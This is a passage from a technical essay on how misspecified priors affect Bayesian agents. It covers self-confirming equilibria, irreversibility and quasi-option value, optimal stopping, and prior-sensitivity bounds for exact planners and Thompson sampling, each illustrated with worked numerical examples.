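They prove that a Bayesian agent that starts with a finite list of models, including the true one, converges to such an equilibrium with probability 1, provided that the optimal strategy is unique and a single action is best under its final beliefs. The beliefs must converge because the weight the agent puts on each model always equals the weight it expects to put on that model later, so it cannot keep swinging between fixed levels. After that, the agent learns nothing more from the actions it keeps taking,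 so it takes them only for their immediate payoff, as an impatient agent with the same beliefs would. Patience still affects which equilibrium the agent reaches.

In the two-armed example, choosing the safe arm is self-confirming for every p below 0.5. But an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses the safe arm from the start only if p is initially below 0.091. Otherwise, it experiments first.

Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) introduced the idea for games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in play, but can be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding, because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do.

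Suppose two partners each earn 1 a year from a contract that either can break. If one does, an arbitrator who doesn't know which of them broke it awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. Each partner is sure that the arbitrator would favor the other, so both keep the contract. The arbitrator then never has to decide, so the partners keep their opposite beliefs even though they see the same events every year. They couldn't both keep the contract in a Nash equilibrium, because whatever the arbitrator's real probabilities are, at least one partner would get 1.5 or more on average by breaking it.

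Fudenberg and Levine also stated theorems giving conditions under which self-confirming equilibria lead to the same outcomes as Nash equilibria. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of them and corrected the theorem with a stricter condition on beliefs. The original conclusion still holds in games where players can always tell who deviated. In the partners' case they can't, because the arbitrator faces the same decision whichever partner breaks the contract.

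The difference between optimistic and pessimistic errors also appears in economic policy. *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) compares a policymaker whose false belief leads to a mistaken new policy with one whose false belief supports an existing bad policy. Introducing the new policy produces evidence that the belief was wrong, but keeping the existing one may not, so the second policymaker must experiment enough with other actions to discover the error.

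*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends these ideas to Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others. If each agent gives positive weight to the truth about the world they share, their predictions become accurate and they approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. But an agent that accurately predicts what happens can still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

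### When the prior stops mattering

A prior that the agent never tests by acting does no harm if the relevant data arrive whatever the agent does. For example, an investor can follow a share's price without buying the share, so two investors with different priors see the same price history, and the merging theorems apply again.

When the agent must act to learn, its loss depends on how cheaply some other policy could learn. Hutter proves a bound that holds for any alternative policy π:

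V*(μ) − V(Bayes, μ) ≤ (1 / w(μ)) × Σ w(ν) × [V*(ν) − V(π, ν)]

Here V* is the best achievable value in an environment, and V(Bayes, μ) is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment μ. The sum is the average shortfall of π, weighted by the prior. No policy has a smaller average shortfall than the Bayes-optimal policy, whose shortfall in μ has weight w(μ) in its average.

Let π be the policy of trying the unknown arm once and then using the better arm. It loses nothing if the unknown arm is good and 0.05 if it is bad. For the agent with prior probability 0.090 that the arm is good, the average shortfall of π is 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.0455. If the arm is good, the agent's loss is therefore at most 0.0455 / 0.09, or about 0.506, and its actual loss is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a failed trial loses only 0.005 and the bound falls to 0.051. An agent that never tried the arm would lose 0.5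 if it were good, so this agent must try it.

The bound implies that if some sequence of policies approaches the best achievable value in every environment in the class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too, for every prior that gives each environment positive weight. Hutter calls such policies self-optimizing and applies the result to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next observation depends only on the current observation, called the state, and the action. The process is ergodic, in Hutter's sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so an agent can always return to a state it has left.

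Suppose the agent wants a high average reward over m steps. If it acts at random for the first k steps, it loses at most a fraction k/m of the total reward, and its estimates of the transition probabilities then have errors of order 1/√k. Both quantities are of order m^(−1/3) when k is about m^(2/3). For a million steps, that is about 10,000 random steps, or 1% of the total. If the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal policy's loss per step shrinks at least this fast, but the bound contains the factor 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight on the truth. The prior's influence disappears as m grows, but this may take a very long time, because dividing w(μ) by 10 can multiply the number of steps needed for the same guarantee by 1,000.

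With discounting, Hutter's result requires the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agent looks, to grow without limit. Weighting the reward at step k by 1/k² meets this condition. At step 1,000, about half the remaining weight lies more than 1,000 steps ahead. Ordinary discounting by a constant γ does not meet it, because the agent always looks equally far ahead.

A growing horizon removes the trap in the two-armed example. With weights of 1/k², the agents with p = 0.090 and p = 0.092 both do best by first trying the unknown arm at step 19. They wait because the reward lost in a failed trial shrinks faster over time than the reward gained from a successful one. An agent with p = 0.01 waits until step 197. Every agent with p above zero eventually tries the arm, so a pessimistic prior only delays learning.

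*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with a bounded horizon may not explore even an ergodic process if its prior is "dogmatic", meaning that it predicts disaster after any departure from some policy. A growing horizon doesn't solve the problem when the class contains every computable environment, because for any prior over that class, some environment leaves the Bayes-optimal agent permanently 0.5 below the best achievable value. The thesis attributes this result to Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect".

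The proof uses an environment in which one action always pays 0.5 and exploring leads into a long stretch with no reward. The later the agent explores, the longer the stretch, so that at step t it takes up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. If the agent kept exploring forever, its true value at the steps where it explores would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its expected value. But the agent always gives this environment at least its prior weight w, so it always expects a value of at least w/2 from taking the action that pays 0.5. It must therefore stop exploring at some point.

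A second environment is identical except that exploring after that point pays 1 at every step. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it stops exploring in the second one too. It earns 0.5 per step forever when it could earn 1, and it will never learn this unless it explores when doing so is not optimal under its prior.

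## Deciding before the evidence is in, and choices that cannot be undone

Data that arrive regardless of what the agent does may still arrive too late to affect a decision. Two agents whose predictions converge in the limit can still make very different predictions at any particular step, and their predictions would converge even if both agents ignored their first million observations. An action due now depends on how far the evidence so far has moved the agent from its prior.

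### How long a prior lasts

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. In Good's *Weight of Evidence*, the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The prior contributes a constant to this sum, while the evidence term grows with each independent observation, on average by the KL divergence of the false hypothesis from the true one. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) describes the same process as an exponential decay in the posterior odds of the false hypothesis.

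A signal that is correct with probability q under either hypothesis adds an average of (2q − 1) × ln(q / (1 − q)) to the log-odds of the true hypothesis. The number of signals an agent needs to reach even odds is approximately its initial log-odds against the true hypothesis divided by this average.

| Accuracy of each signal | Average gain in log-odds | Signals needed from odds of 1 to 9 | Signals needed from odds of 1 to 999 |
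|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0008 | 2,750 | 8,630 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 27 | 85 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If one agent starts lower than another by g in log-odds, it reaches any given threshold later by about g divided by the rate. For the doctors with priors of 0.010 and 0.011, g is 0.096, which is only 12% of what an 80% accurate signal adds on average.

The evidence an agent receives can differ widely from these averages. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) reports a result that Alan Turing found while planning codebreaking work. If the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis, measured in natural logarithms, is normally distributed with mean m, its variance is 2m. When the average evidence just offsets prior odds of 1 to 999, the standard deviation is 3.7, and the agent falls short of even odds about half the time. To be 95% sure of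 passing even odds with signals that are 60% accurate, the agent needs about 200 signals, compared with the 85 that offset the prior odds on average.

Suppose one agent gives a true hypothesis a prior of 0.5, another gives it 0.001, and both must act after seeing 20 signals that are each 60% accurate. If 12 of the signals favor the hypothesis, the agents' posteriors are 0.84 and 0.005. They will eventually agree as more signals arrive, but for now they will act differently in any decision where the best action changes at a probability between 0.005 and 0.84.

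*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) notes that more time doesn't help if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero or the data can't distinguish the hypotheses.

### A one-way door

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step by staying where it is. A one-way door leads to a place where the reward is either 1 on every step, with probability p, or 0 on every step. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent can enter now, or wait one step for a single 80% accurate signal about which reward is behind the door and then make a final choice.

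Entering now has a value of p, and never entering has a value of 0.5. An agent that waits earns 0.5 on the first step, which carries 10% of the total weight, then enters after a good signal and stays after a bad one. The value of waiting is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × [p × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0)] = 0.41 + 0.45p

If p is below 0.2, the agent never enters, because even a good signal would leave the door's posterior below 0.5. If p is between 0.2 and about 0.745, it waits for the signal, and if p is higher, it enters at once.

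| Prior probability that the door is good | Value of entering now | Value of waiting | First action | Value if the door is good | Value if the door is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.740 | 0.743 | Wait | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.7475 | Enter | 1 | 0 |

Under either agent's prior, the other agent's choice has an expected loss of at most 0.003, well within the average-loss bound. But if the door is bad, the second agent gets nothing forever, while the first gets 0.41 on average. The two priors differ by only 0.053 in log-odds, about 6% of what the signal adds on average, but the second agent acts before the signal arrives.

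Few people could tell these priors apart by introspection. Turing's team scored evidence in decibans, and one deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in weight of evidence that human intuition can detect. The gap between 0.74 and 0.75 is less than a quarter of a deciban.

The first action also depends on what the agent expects to learn, which is part of its prior. At p = 0.74, an agent that thought the signal was 79% accurate would enter at once. An agent that was certain the door gave a reward of exactly 0.74 per step would also enter at once, because no signal could change its estimate.

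The agent that enters a bad door learns from the first payoff that it chose wrongly. Unlike an agent that never tries an unfamiliar option, it has all the evidence it needs, but it can no longer act on that evidence.

### Option value

With no signal to wait for, the agent would enter whenever p was above 0.5. The chance to learn raises that threshold to 0.745. Economists call this the irreversibility effect and trace it to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Henry from the same year.

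Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a two-period version in which an owner must decide whether to develop a natural area. Developing in the first period brings a known benefit. In the second period, developed land brings either a gain or a loss, and an owner who has waited can find out which before deciding. Developing in the first period is best only if the known benefit exceeds the probability of the loss times its size. The possible gain does not affect the comparison, because an owner who waits can still collect it by developing after good news.

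The "quasi-option value" is the value of waiting with the information minus the value of waiting without it. In the door example, at p = 0.74, waiting is worth 0.743 with the signal and 0.716 without it, so the quasi-option value is 0.027. Entering immediately is worth 0.740, so waiting without the signal loses 0.024. This loss is smaller than the quasi-option value, so the agent waits. At p = 0.75, the quasi-option value is 0.0225 and the loss from delay is 0.025, so the agent enters. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same rule for business investment, that a business should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

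The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. Committing can still be right when all three are present. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of an action, which may still exceed its costs.

### When the prospect of learning favors waiting

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) gives a general criterion. An agent that expects information should commit less if greater commitment makes that information less valuable. In the door example, information is worth up to 0.135 to an agent that stays and nothing to one that has entered.

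Salanié and Treich (2009) prove in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the effect always holds when the payoffs from the first and second decisions add up and the agent can raise its investment later but never lower it. Under these conditions, an extra unit invested today affects the later decision only if the agent then wants to have invested less. With better information, the agent can avoid that regret, which gives it a reason to start smaller.

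The result depends on the hard constraint. When Salanié and Treich replace it with smooth adjustment costs, so that reversing course is expensive but possible, the prospect of learning can raise or lower the first investment, depending on fine details of the cost function. Many real decisions that people call irreversible are also expensive but possible to reverse.

The chance to learn can also be a reason to act sooner, when the action itself produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann credit this point to Freeman and to Miller and Lad, and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Suppose the agent at the door has no signal to wait for, but can send a tenth of its resources through irreversibly and learn from the first payoff whether the door is good. That plan is worth 0.45 + 0.505p, so it beats staying when p is above 0.099.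 Without the trial, the agent would commit nothing until p reached 0.5.

In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024), a larger investment speeds up learning, and under some conditions the best policy is to invest gradually. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) studies a version in which each investment immediately brings extra observations. Fisher and Hanemann argue, however, that in environmental decisions the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy, and that research can reduce this uncertainty without any development.

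Climate policy is a disputed case. Salanié and Treich confirm an earlier finding that, in a model with quadratic benefits and damages, an agent emits more today if it expects to learn how harmful emissions are. It can cut more later if necessary, so it has less reason to cut now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if "prudence", a measure of how strongly risk encourages saving, is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, this means that the coefficient of relative risk aversion must be below 1.

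Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are rarer than this literature suggests, because several conditions that others called necessary are only sufficient. They accept two real violations. One requires an oddly shaped benefit function, and the other involves a saver who strongly prefers steady consumption and therefore saves less when expecting to learn about future returns. Their argument about the conditions is convincing, but part of their case rests on a new definition of flexibility. In their example of a firm choosing its capital stock, the most flexible choice is sometimes the largest stock and sometimes the smallest, so a result that others counted as a violation becomes an instance of the effect.

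### How much evidence to gather

An agent that can keep waiting faces an optimal stopping problem. Suppose a new 80% accurate signal about the door arrives at every step. The agent then enters only when its posterior reaches about 0.84. This threshold is the same for every prior, but the prior determines how much evidence the agent needs to reach it.

| Prior probability that the door is good | Lead of good signals over bad ones needed | Average wait if the door is good, in steps | Probability of ever entering if the door is bad | Value if the door is good |
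|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 1.7 | 1/4 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3.3 | 1/16 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 1/64 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8.3 | 1/1,024 | 0.72 |

Sequential testing has the same structure. Each observation adds to the agent's loss, and the agent decides when to stop and choose between two hypotheses. *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) gives the standard rule, which is to stop when the posterior leaves a fixed interval. When the rule is written in terms of the log-likelihood ratio of the data, both stopping thresholds shift by the prior log-odds.

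Campbell, Gaitsgori and Groenewald (2025), in *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control*, derive the error rates when evidence arrives continuously. Suppose the agent stops when its posterior reaches 0.05 or 0.95. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with a prior of 0.5 wrongly rejects it 5% of the time. The error rate rises to 47% with a prior of 0.1 and 82% with a prior of 0.06. With a prior of 0.05 or below, the agent rejects the hypothesis without making any observations. An agent with a prior of 0.1 expects to observe for only about a third as long as an agent with a prior of 0.5 expects to.

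With more than two hypotheses, the prior can affect the stopping rule itself. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) allows any prior over an unknown trend and finds that the long-run stopping boundaries depend on that prior. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) shows that an agent with a set of priors may stop when an agent with any single prior from the set would continue.

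In other stopping problems, the agent can't return to an option it has passed up. Suppose it sees values drawn independently from one distribution and must accept or reject each as it arrives. According to *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), the best rule for a known distribution picks the largest value with probability about 0.58, but has no guarantee above zero if the assumed distribution is arbitrarily wrong. For example, suppose an agent expects 100 values between 0 and 1, but they actually range from 0 to 100. It will almost always take the first value, which is the largest only 1% of the time.

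Small errors do much less harm. If the assumed distribution of each value is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation, the assumed and true joint distributions of all 100 values are at most 0.1 apart, so the rule still succeeds with probability at least about 0.48.

### Does irreversibility make actions more sensitive?

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes irreversible investment as "especially sensitive to risk". The door example is consistent with this, since the threshold for entering rises from 0.66 to 0.83 as the signal's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. But this shows that the threshold depends on how much there is to learn, not that a small change in the prior is more likely to change the action.

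To isolate the effect of irreversibility, suppose the agent can walk back through the door after one step, when it has learned from the payoff whether the place is good. Everything else, including the signal, stays the same.

| | One-way door | Two-way door |
|---|---|---|
| Prior above which the agent enters at once | 0.745 | 0.227 |
| Range of priors where the margin between entering and waiting is below 0.01 | 0.036 wide | 0.11 wide |
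| Loss from entering instead of waiting, if the door is bad | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| Loss from waiting instead of entering, if the door is good | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At each door, the agent's first action switches between waiting and entering at exactly one prior. If the agent's prior is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 in that prior is about as likely to change the action at one door as at the other. Near-ties between waiting and entering are rarer at the one-way door. Irreversibility moves the threshold from about 0.227 to about 0.745, so it makes the action more sensitive to small errors for agents with priors near 0.745 and less sensitive for those with priors near 0.227.

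In the true world, the agent loses ten times as much by entering a bad door if the door is one-way, because it can't correct the mistake after the first step. It loses the same amount by waiting too long at a good door whether or not the door is one-way. If the door were about to close, though, staying would be irreversible too, and the agent would lose 0.5 by wrongly entering or by wrongly staying.

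Even at a one-way door, a small difference between priors has a large effect only if the evidence arrives in large pieces. If the same information came as a continuous stream of weak signals, an agent starting 0.053 below the entry threshold in log-odds would soon cross it in most cases. If the door was bad, the agent would still enter about 95% of the time, so its results would be close to those of an agent that entered at once. With a single 80% accurate signal, the agent that waits enters a bad door only 20% of the time.

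## How the cost of a slightly wrong prior grows over many steps

In the one-way door example, a single early choice determined most of what followed. An agent that makes many choices can instead lose a little at each one because its prior is slightly wrong. How fast these losses add up depends on how the agent turns its prior into actions.

### An agent that plans exactly

Suppose an agent acts for H steps, and the best and worst possible rewards at each step differ by B. It plans with the prior Q when the right prior is P. For any fixed policy, only the draw of the environment depends on the prior, so the total variation distance between the joint distributions of environments and histories under P and Q is again exactly TV(P, Q), however long the histories are. The total reward lies in a range of width H·B, so the policy's expected total rewards under P and Q differ by at most H·B·TV(P,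 Q).

An exact planner in effect chooses a whole policy before the first step. The one-decision bound therefore applies with H·B as the range of utilities, and planning with the wrong prior loses at most

2 · H · B · TV(P, Q)

in total, or 2·B·TV(P, Q) per step.

The total loss can grow in proportion to H. Suppose the agent in the earlier betting example, which uses 0.50 when the right probability of A is 0.51, repeats its bet at every step and learns the results only at the end. It may bet on B every time and lose 0.02 × H on average, which equals the bound. If it learns the result of the first bet immediately, it loses 0.02 in total, whatever H is. The loss keeps growing only if the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its error, or gets it too late to use.

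### Thompson sampling

Exact planning over many steps is often impractical. A common alternative is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933 for clinical trials. At each step, the agent draws one environment from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that environment.

The random draw in Thompson sampling smooths out the jumps in an exact planner's behavior. In the earlier two-armed example, if the unknown arm is good, moving the prior from 0.090 to 0.092 raises an exact planner's value from 0.5 to 1. A Thompson sampler's value rises only from 0.749 to 0.752, because it tries the arm at each step with probability equal to its prior until it learns whether the arm is good.

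However, the exact planner's bound depends on the planner being optimal under its own prior. Because Thompson sampling is not optimal under its prior, bounding its loss requires a different argument.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied two-armed bandits with a finite list of possible models. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true model. If p is the prior weight on the true model, the regret over H steps is at most a constant times √(H/p) for a poor prior and √((1 − p)·H) for a good one. They also proved matching lower bounds. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 can move the prior by as little as 0.0099 in total variation distance, but it multiplies the bound for poor priors by ten. This is partly because a Thompson sampler draws the true model only about once every 1/p steps until its data raise that model's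 weight.

Kveton and colleagues (2021) considered a wrong prior mean for bandits with normally distributed rewards and independent normal priors on the arms. Their bound on the loss grows roughly as H². Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound for any two priors, provided that the mean rewards of any two actions in the same environment differ by at most B. Averaged over environments drawn from P, the total reward of Thompson sampling with prior Q differs from its total with prior P by at most

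2 · H² · B · TV(P, Q)

This bound does not depend on the number of actions. For priors with unbounded rewards, such as normal priors, they proved a version with an extra logarithmic factor. In Kveton and colleagues' setting, that version is tighter by a factor of at least the square root of the number of actions.

The proof compares two Thompson samplers, one with each prior, in environments drawn from P. Their histories can differ in distribution only because they choose actions differently. The TV between the histories is therefore at most the sum, over the H steps, of the expected TV between their action probabilities given the same history. Each action depends on a single draw from the posterior, so the action probabilities are no further apart than the posteriors. By the earlier average bound, the expected TV between the posteriors is at most 2·TV(P, Q) at every step. Summing over the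 steps bounds the TV between the histories by 2·H·TV(P, Q). A change in history can alter the total reward by at most H·B, so the expected total rewards differ by at most 2·H²·B·TV(P, Q).

### A case where the loss grows as H²

Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed an example in which the loss grows this fast. One of very many ordinary arms gives a reward of almost 1, and the rest give almost 0. A special arm gives a reward of 1 with a small probability ε. Otherwise its reward is almost 0, but the exact value identifies the good ordinary arm.

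A Thompson sampler with the right prior pulls the special arm with probability about ε at each step, because that arm might give a reward of 1. That pull reveals the best arm, and the sampler then gets a reward of almost 1 per step. A second sampler has a prior that rules out a reward of 1 from the special arm, so it never pulls that arm and can only guess which of the others is best. The two priors are only ε apart in total variation, but the second sampler's total reward is lower by about ε·H²/2, a quarter of the upper bound.

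With H = 100, ε = 0.0001 and a million ordinary arms, the first sampler earns about 0.5 in total and the second earns about 0.005. An exact planner with either prior would pull the special arm first, because of what it reveals, and earn about 99. The quadratic growth in this example therefore measures the prior's effect on an agent that performs very badly even with the right prior.

A wrong prior can also help a Thompson sampler. If the special arm never gives a reward of 1, an agent that wrongly assigns probability ε to that reward will sometimes pull the arm and learn from it, so it collects more reward than the agent with the right prior. The bound limits the difference in either direction. An exact planner can never gain from a wrong prior when rewards are averaged over the right one.

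### Which other agents the bound covers

The proof uses only one fact about Thompson sampling, that a small change in the posterior causes a small change in the action probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues call a rule "n-Monte Carlo" if, after any history, changing the prior changes the action probabilities by at most n times as much as it changes the posterior, with both changes measured in total variation (TV). The bound for such a rule is 2·n·H²·B·TV(P, Q).

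Any rule that bases its action on n independent draws from the posterior qualifies, because the TV distance between two posteriors grows at most n-fold when the agent takes n draws instead of one. For example, an agent that draws k environments and takes the action with the highest reward in any of them has n = k. Rules that look ahead can have a much larger n. For a rule that simulates one further observation for each action, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a formula for n that gives 4,600 with 20 actions and 10 draws at each of the rule's two stages.

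The paper also describes a rule that is not n-Monte Carlo for any n. This rule always pulls a particular arm if the prior gives that arm any probability of being the best. Raising that probability from zero to one in a billion can change the action at every step and lose H·B in total, so no bound proportional to TV can hold for this rule. An exact planner isn't n-Monte Carlo either, because its action can switch completely near a tie, but its own bound still holds.

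### When the horizon is long compared with 1/TV

The table uses a TV of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1. The last column applies to the special-arm example, with so many ordinary arms that guessing almost never succeeds.

| Steps H | H × TV | Largest possible loss | Bound for an exact planner | Bound for Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling's loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
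| 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 9,000 |

Once H × TV reaches 1/2, the Thompson sampling bound is at least as large as the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The exact planner's bound is informative at any horizon if TV is below 1/2. But at H × TV = 1/2, it allows a total loss of B, the loss from choosing the worst action instead of the best for one step.

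The example shows that Thompson sampling's problem at long horizons is real, and not just the result of a loose bound. By step 1,000, the agent with the right prior has a 63% chance of having tried the special arm, which the other agent never tries. Over those 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 in the prior loses 37% of the possible reward, and over 10,000 steps it loses 90%.

In many problems, though, a longer horizon makes the prior matter less per step, because the agent's ordinary actions reveal which environment it is in. Liu and Li's bounds grow only as √H, so the regret per step goes to zero whenever the true model has positive weight. For large H, those bounds are more useful than the H² bound, which is better suited to short tasks, such as recommending a few news articles before the reader leaves the site.

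### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

An agent that faces many short tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones, an approach called meta-learning. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for two common families of priors, the number of earlier tasks needed to estimate the prior to within ε in TV grows as 1/ε². To keep the guaranteed limit on loss per task fixed as the task length H grows, ε must shrink as 1/H². The number of earlier tasks in the guarantee therefore grows as H⁴, so doubling the length of each task multiplies that number by 16.

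One simulation used tasks with six arms and ten steps. The arms formed two groups of three, and rewards within a group had a correlation of 0.9. One Thompson sampler had the right prior, and another wrongly treated the arms as independent with equal means. Two others estimated the prior from up to 5,000 tasks, and both soon did better than the agent with the wrong prior. The one that estimated the means and correlations came close to the agent with the right prior, but the one that estimated only the means leveled off at a much lower reward because its correlations were still wrong.

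Another simulation had 20 arms, ten steps and 16 possible tasks. Four of the tasks had probability 9/40 each and the other twelve had 1/120 each, while the wrong prior treated all 16 as equally likely. The two priors are 0.65 apart in TV, which makes the bound 130·B, far above the largest possible loss of 10·B. With the right prior, a Thompson sampler pulls the best arm on its first step about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the wrong prior.

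Four of the arms in this simulation never gave much reward, but pulling them could quickly identify the task. Thompson sampling never pulled them, whichever prior it used, because none of them was the best arm in any task. An agent that looked one step ahead pulled them first. With the right prior, this agent collected much more reward than any of the Thompson samplers, including the one that also had the right prior.

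### Priors that exclude the truth and tasks that change

The average bounds still hold when the right prior puts a small probability on environments that the agent has ruled out. If one of these is the true environment, the loss can continue forever. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studies Thompson sampling with a finite list of models that does not include the truth. The posterior concentrates exponentially fast on a set of models that the agent's data may never narrow down further. Every model outside this set predicts worse than some model inside it, whatever action the agent takes.

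Total regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In one of Dai's simulations, the agent assumes that reward is a quadratic function of its action, but the true function has a dip around the peak. Over 20,000 steps, the average regret per step settles at a constant instead of falling to zero, and the agent's best-fitting parameters differ from run to run. If such worlds have a total probability of ε and the agent loses c at every step in them, they add ε·c·H to its expected loss over H steps.

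Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, train neural networks on tasks drawn from a prior to choose measurements, decide when to stop and recommend an answer. The trained networks stay fixed while they work on new tasks, so they are a fixed policy and the first step of the exact planner's argument applies directly. If the new tasks come from a distribution 0.05 away in TV, a success rate of 90% can fall no lower than 85%, however many measurements each task takes. In a test on geological survey data, two versions of the system reached their 90% target for locating the highest copper concentration in regions outside the training data.

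### Errors about a hidden starting state

Control engineers study a similar problem, in which the prior concerns the hidden starting state of a system and the agent sees only noisy measurements. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove that if costs are bounded, the lowest achievable expected cost varies continuously with the prior in total variation. They also bound the extra discounted cost of planning with the wrong prior. Their TV is twice the one used here, so in the present terms the bound is

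4 · C · TV(P, Q) / (1 − β)

where C is the largest cost per step and β is the discount factor. Because costs are never negative, the exact planner's argument gives half of this. The factor 1/(1 − β) replaces the number of steps and equals 100 when β is 0.99.

Weak convergence does not guarantee this. In Kara and Yüksel's first counterexample, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's loss is the square of its estimation error. Half of the time the sensor shows the state, and otherwise it shows 0. After a reading of 0, the probability that the state is 1 is therefore 1/3, so the best estimate is 1/3. The expected loss is 1/6.

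Suppose the agent believes that the possible states are 1/n and 1. It takes every reading of 0 as a sensor failure, so it thinks the two states are equally likely and guesses about 1/2. As n grows, its prior converges weakly to the correct one. By direct calculation, the cost it expects approaches 1/8 and its actual cost approaches 3/16, though the paper gives 3/16 as the limit of the expected cost. The extra loss approaches 3/16 − 1/6, or about 0.02, rather than 0.

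The problem is that the sensor treats 0 and 1/n as completely different, however close they are. If the sensor adds normally distributed noise to the state, its readings have almost the same distribution in both cases. Kara and Yüksel prove that with such a sensor, the extra loss goes to zero under weak convergence if costs are bounded and continuous and the action set is compact. With many steps and discounting, the distribution of the next state must also vary continuously with the current state and action.

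This matters for agents that estimate a prior from data. If the agent uses the observed values as its prior, with equal weight on each, the prior converges weakly to the true distribution as the sample grows. But if the true distribution is continuous, the total variation (TV) distance between them stays at 1, so the TV bounds never become useful. Estimating a smooth density instead can make the TV distance shrink.

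### Small errors that double

Even with a well-behaved sensor, a tiny error about the starting state can grow. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the state x doubles at every step. One prior puts the starting state at exactly 0, and the other puts it at 1/n or −1/n with equal probability. The agent chooses a number u between −1 and 1 and incurs a cost of (x + u)² while x is between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, the paper gives the cost as (1 + u)², which the agent could reduce to zero by choosing u = −1. The example works if the cost is (sign(x) + u)² instead.

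With this correction and a sensor that reveals nothing, u = 0 is the best choice under both priors, but the value still jumps, because the long-run average cost is 0 if the state starts at exactly 0 and 1 if it starts at 1/n or −1/n, however large n is.

A small change to the example makes the wrong prior harmful too. Suppose the sensor shows the state plus normally distributed noise, and the agent is certain that the state started at 0 when it really started at 1/n or −1/n. The agent attributes every reading to noise and always chooses u = 0. Once the state leaves the range from −1 to 1, the agent loses 1 at every step, while an agent with the right prior soon learns the state's sign and loses almost nothing.

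If n is a million, these losses begin after about 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after that account for 82% of the total weight. The discounted loss goes to zero as n grows, but getting it below 1% of the maximum would require a starting error of about 10⁻¹³⁸.

In other systems, an error about the starting state fades. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review a condition on how much the next-state distributions from two different states overlap. If the overlap is at least 0.6 for every pair of states, the expected total variation distance between the right and wrong beliefs falls by at least 20% per step with any sensor, so after 20 steps it is at most about 1% of its original size. The wrong prior must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the right prior.

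In a bandit problem, the hidden state is the set of average payoffs, which never changes, so the overlap is zero and the condition fails.

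## Universal priors and the choice of reference machine

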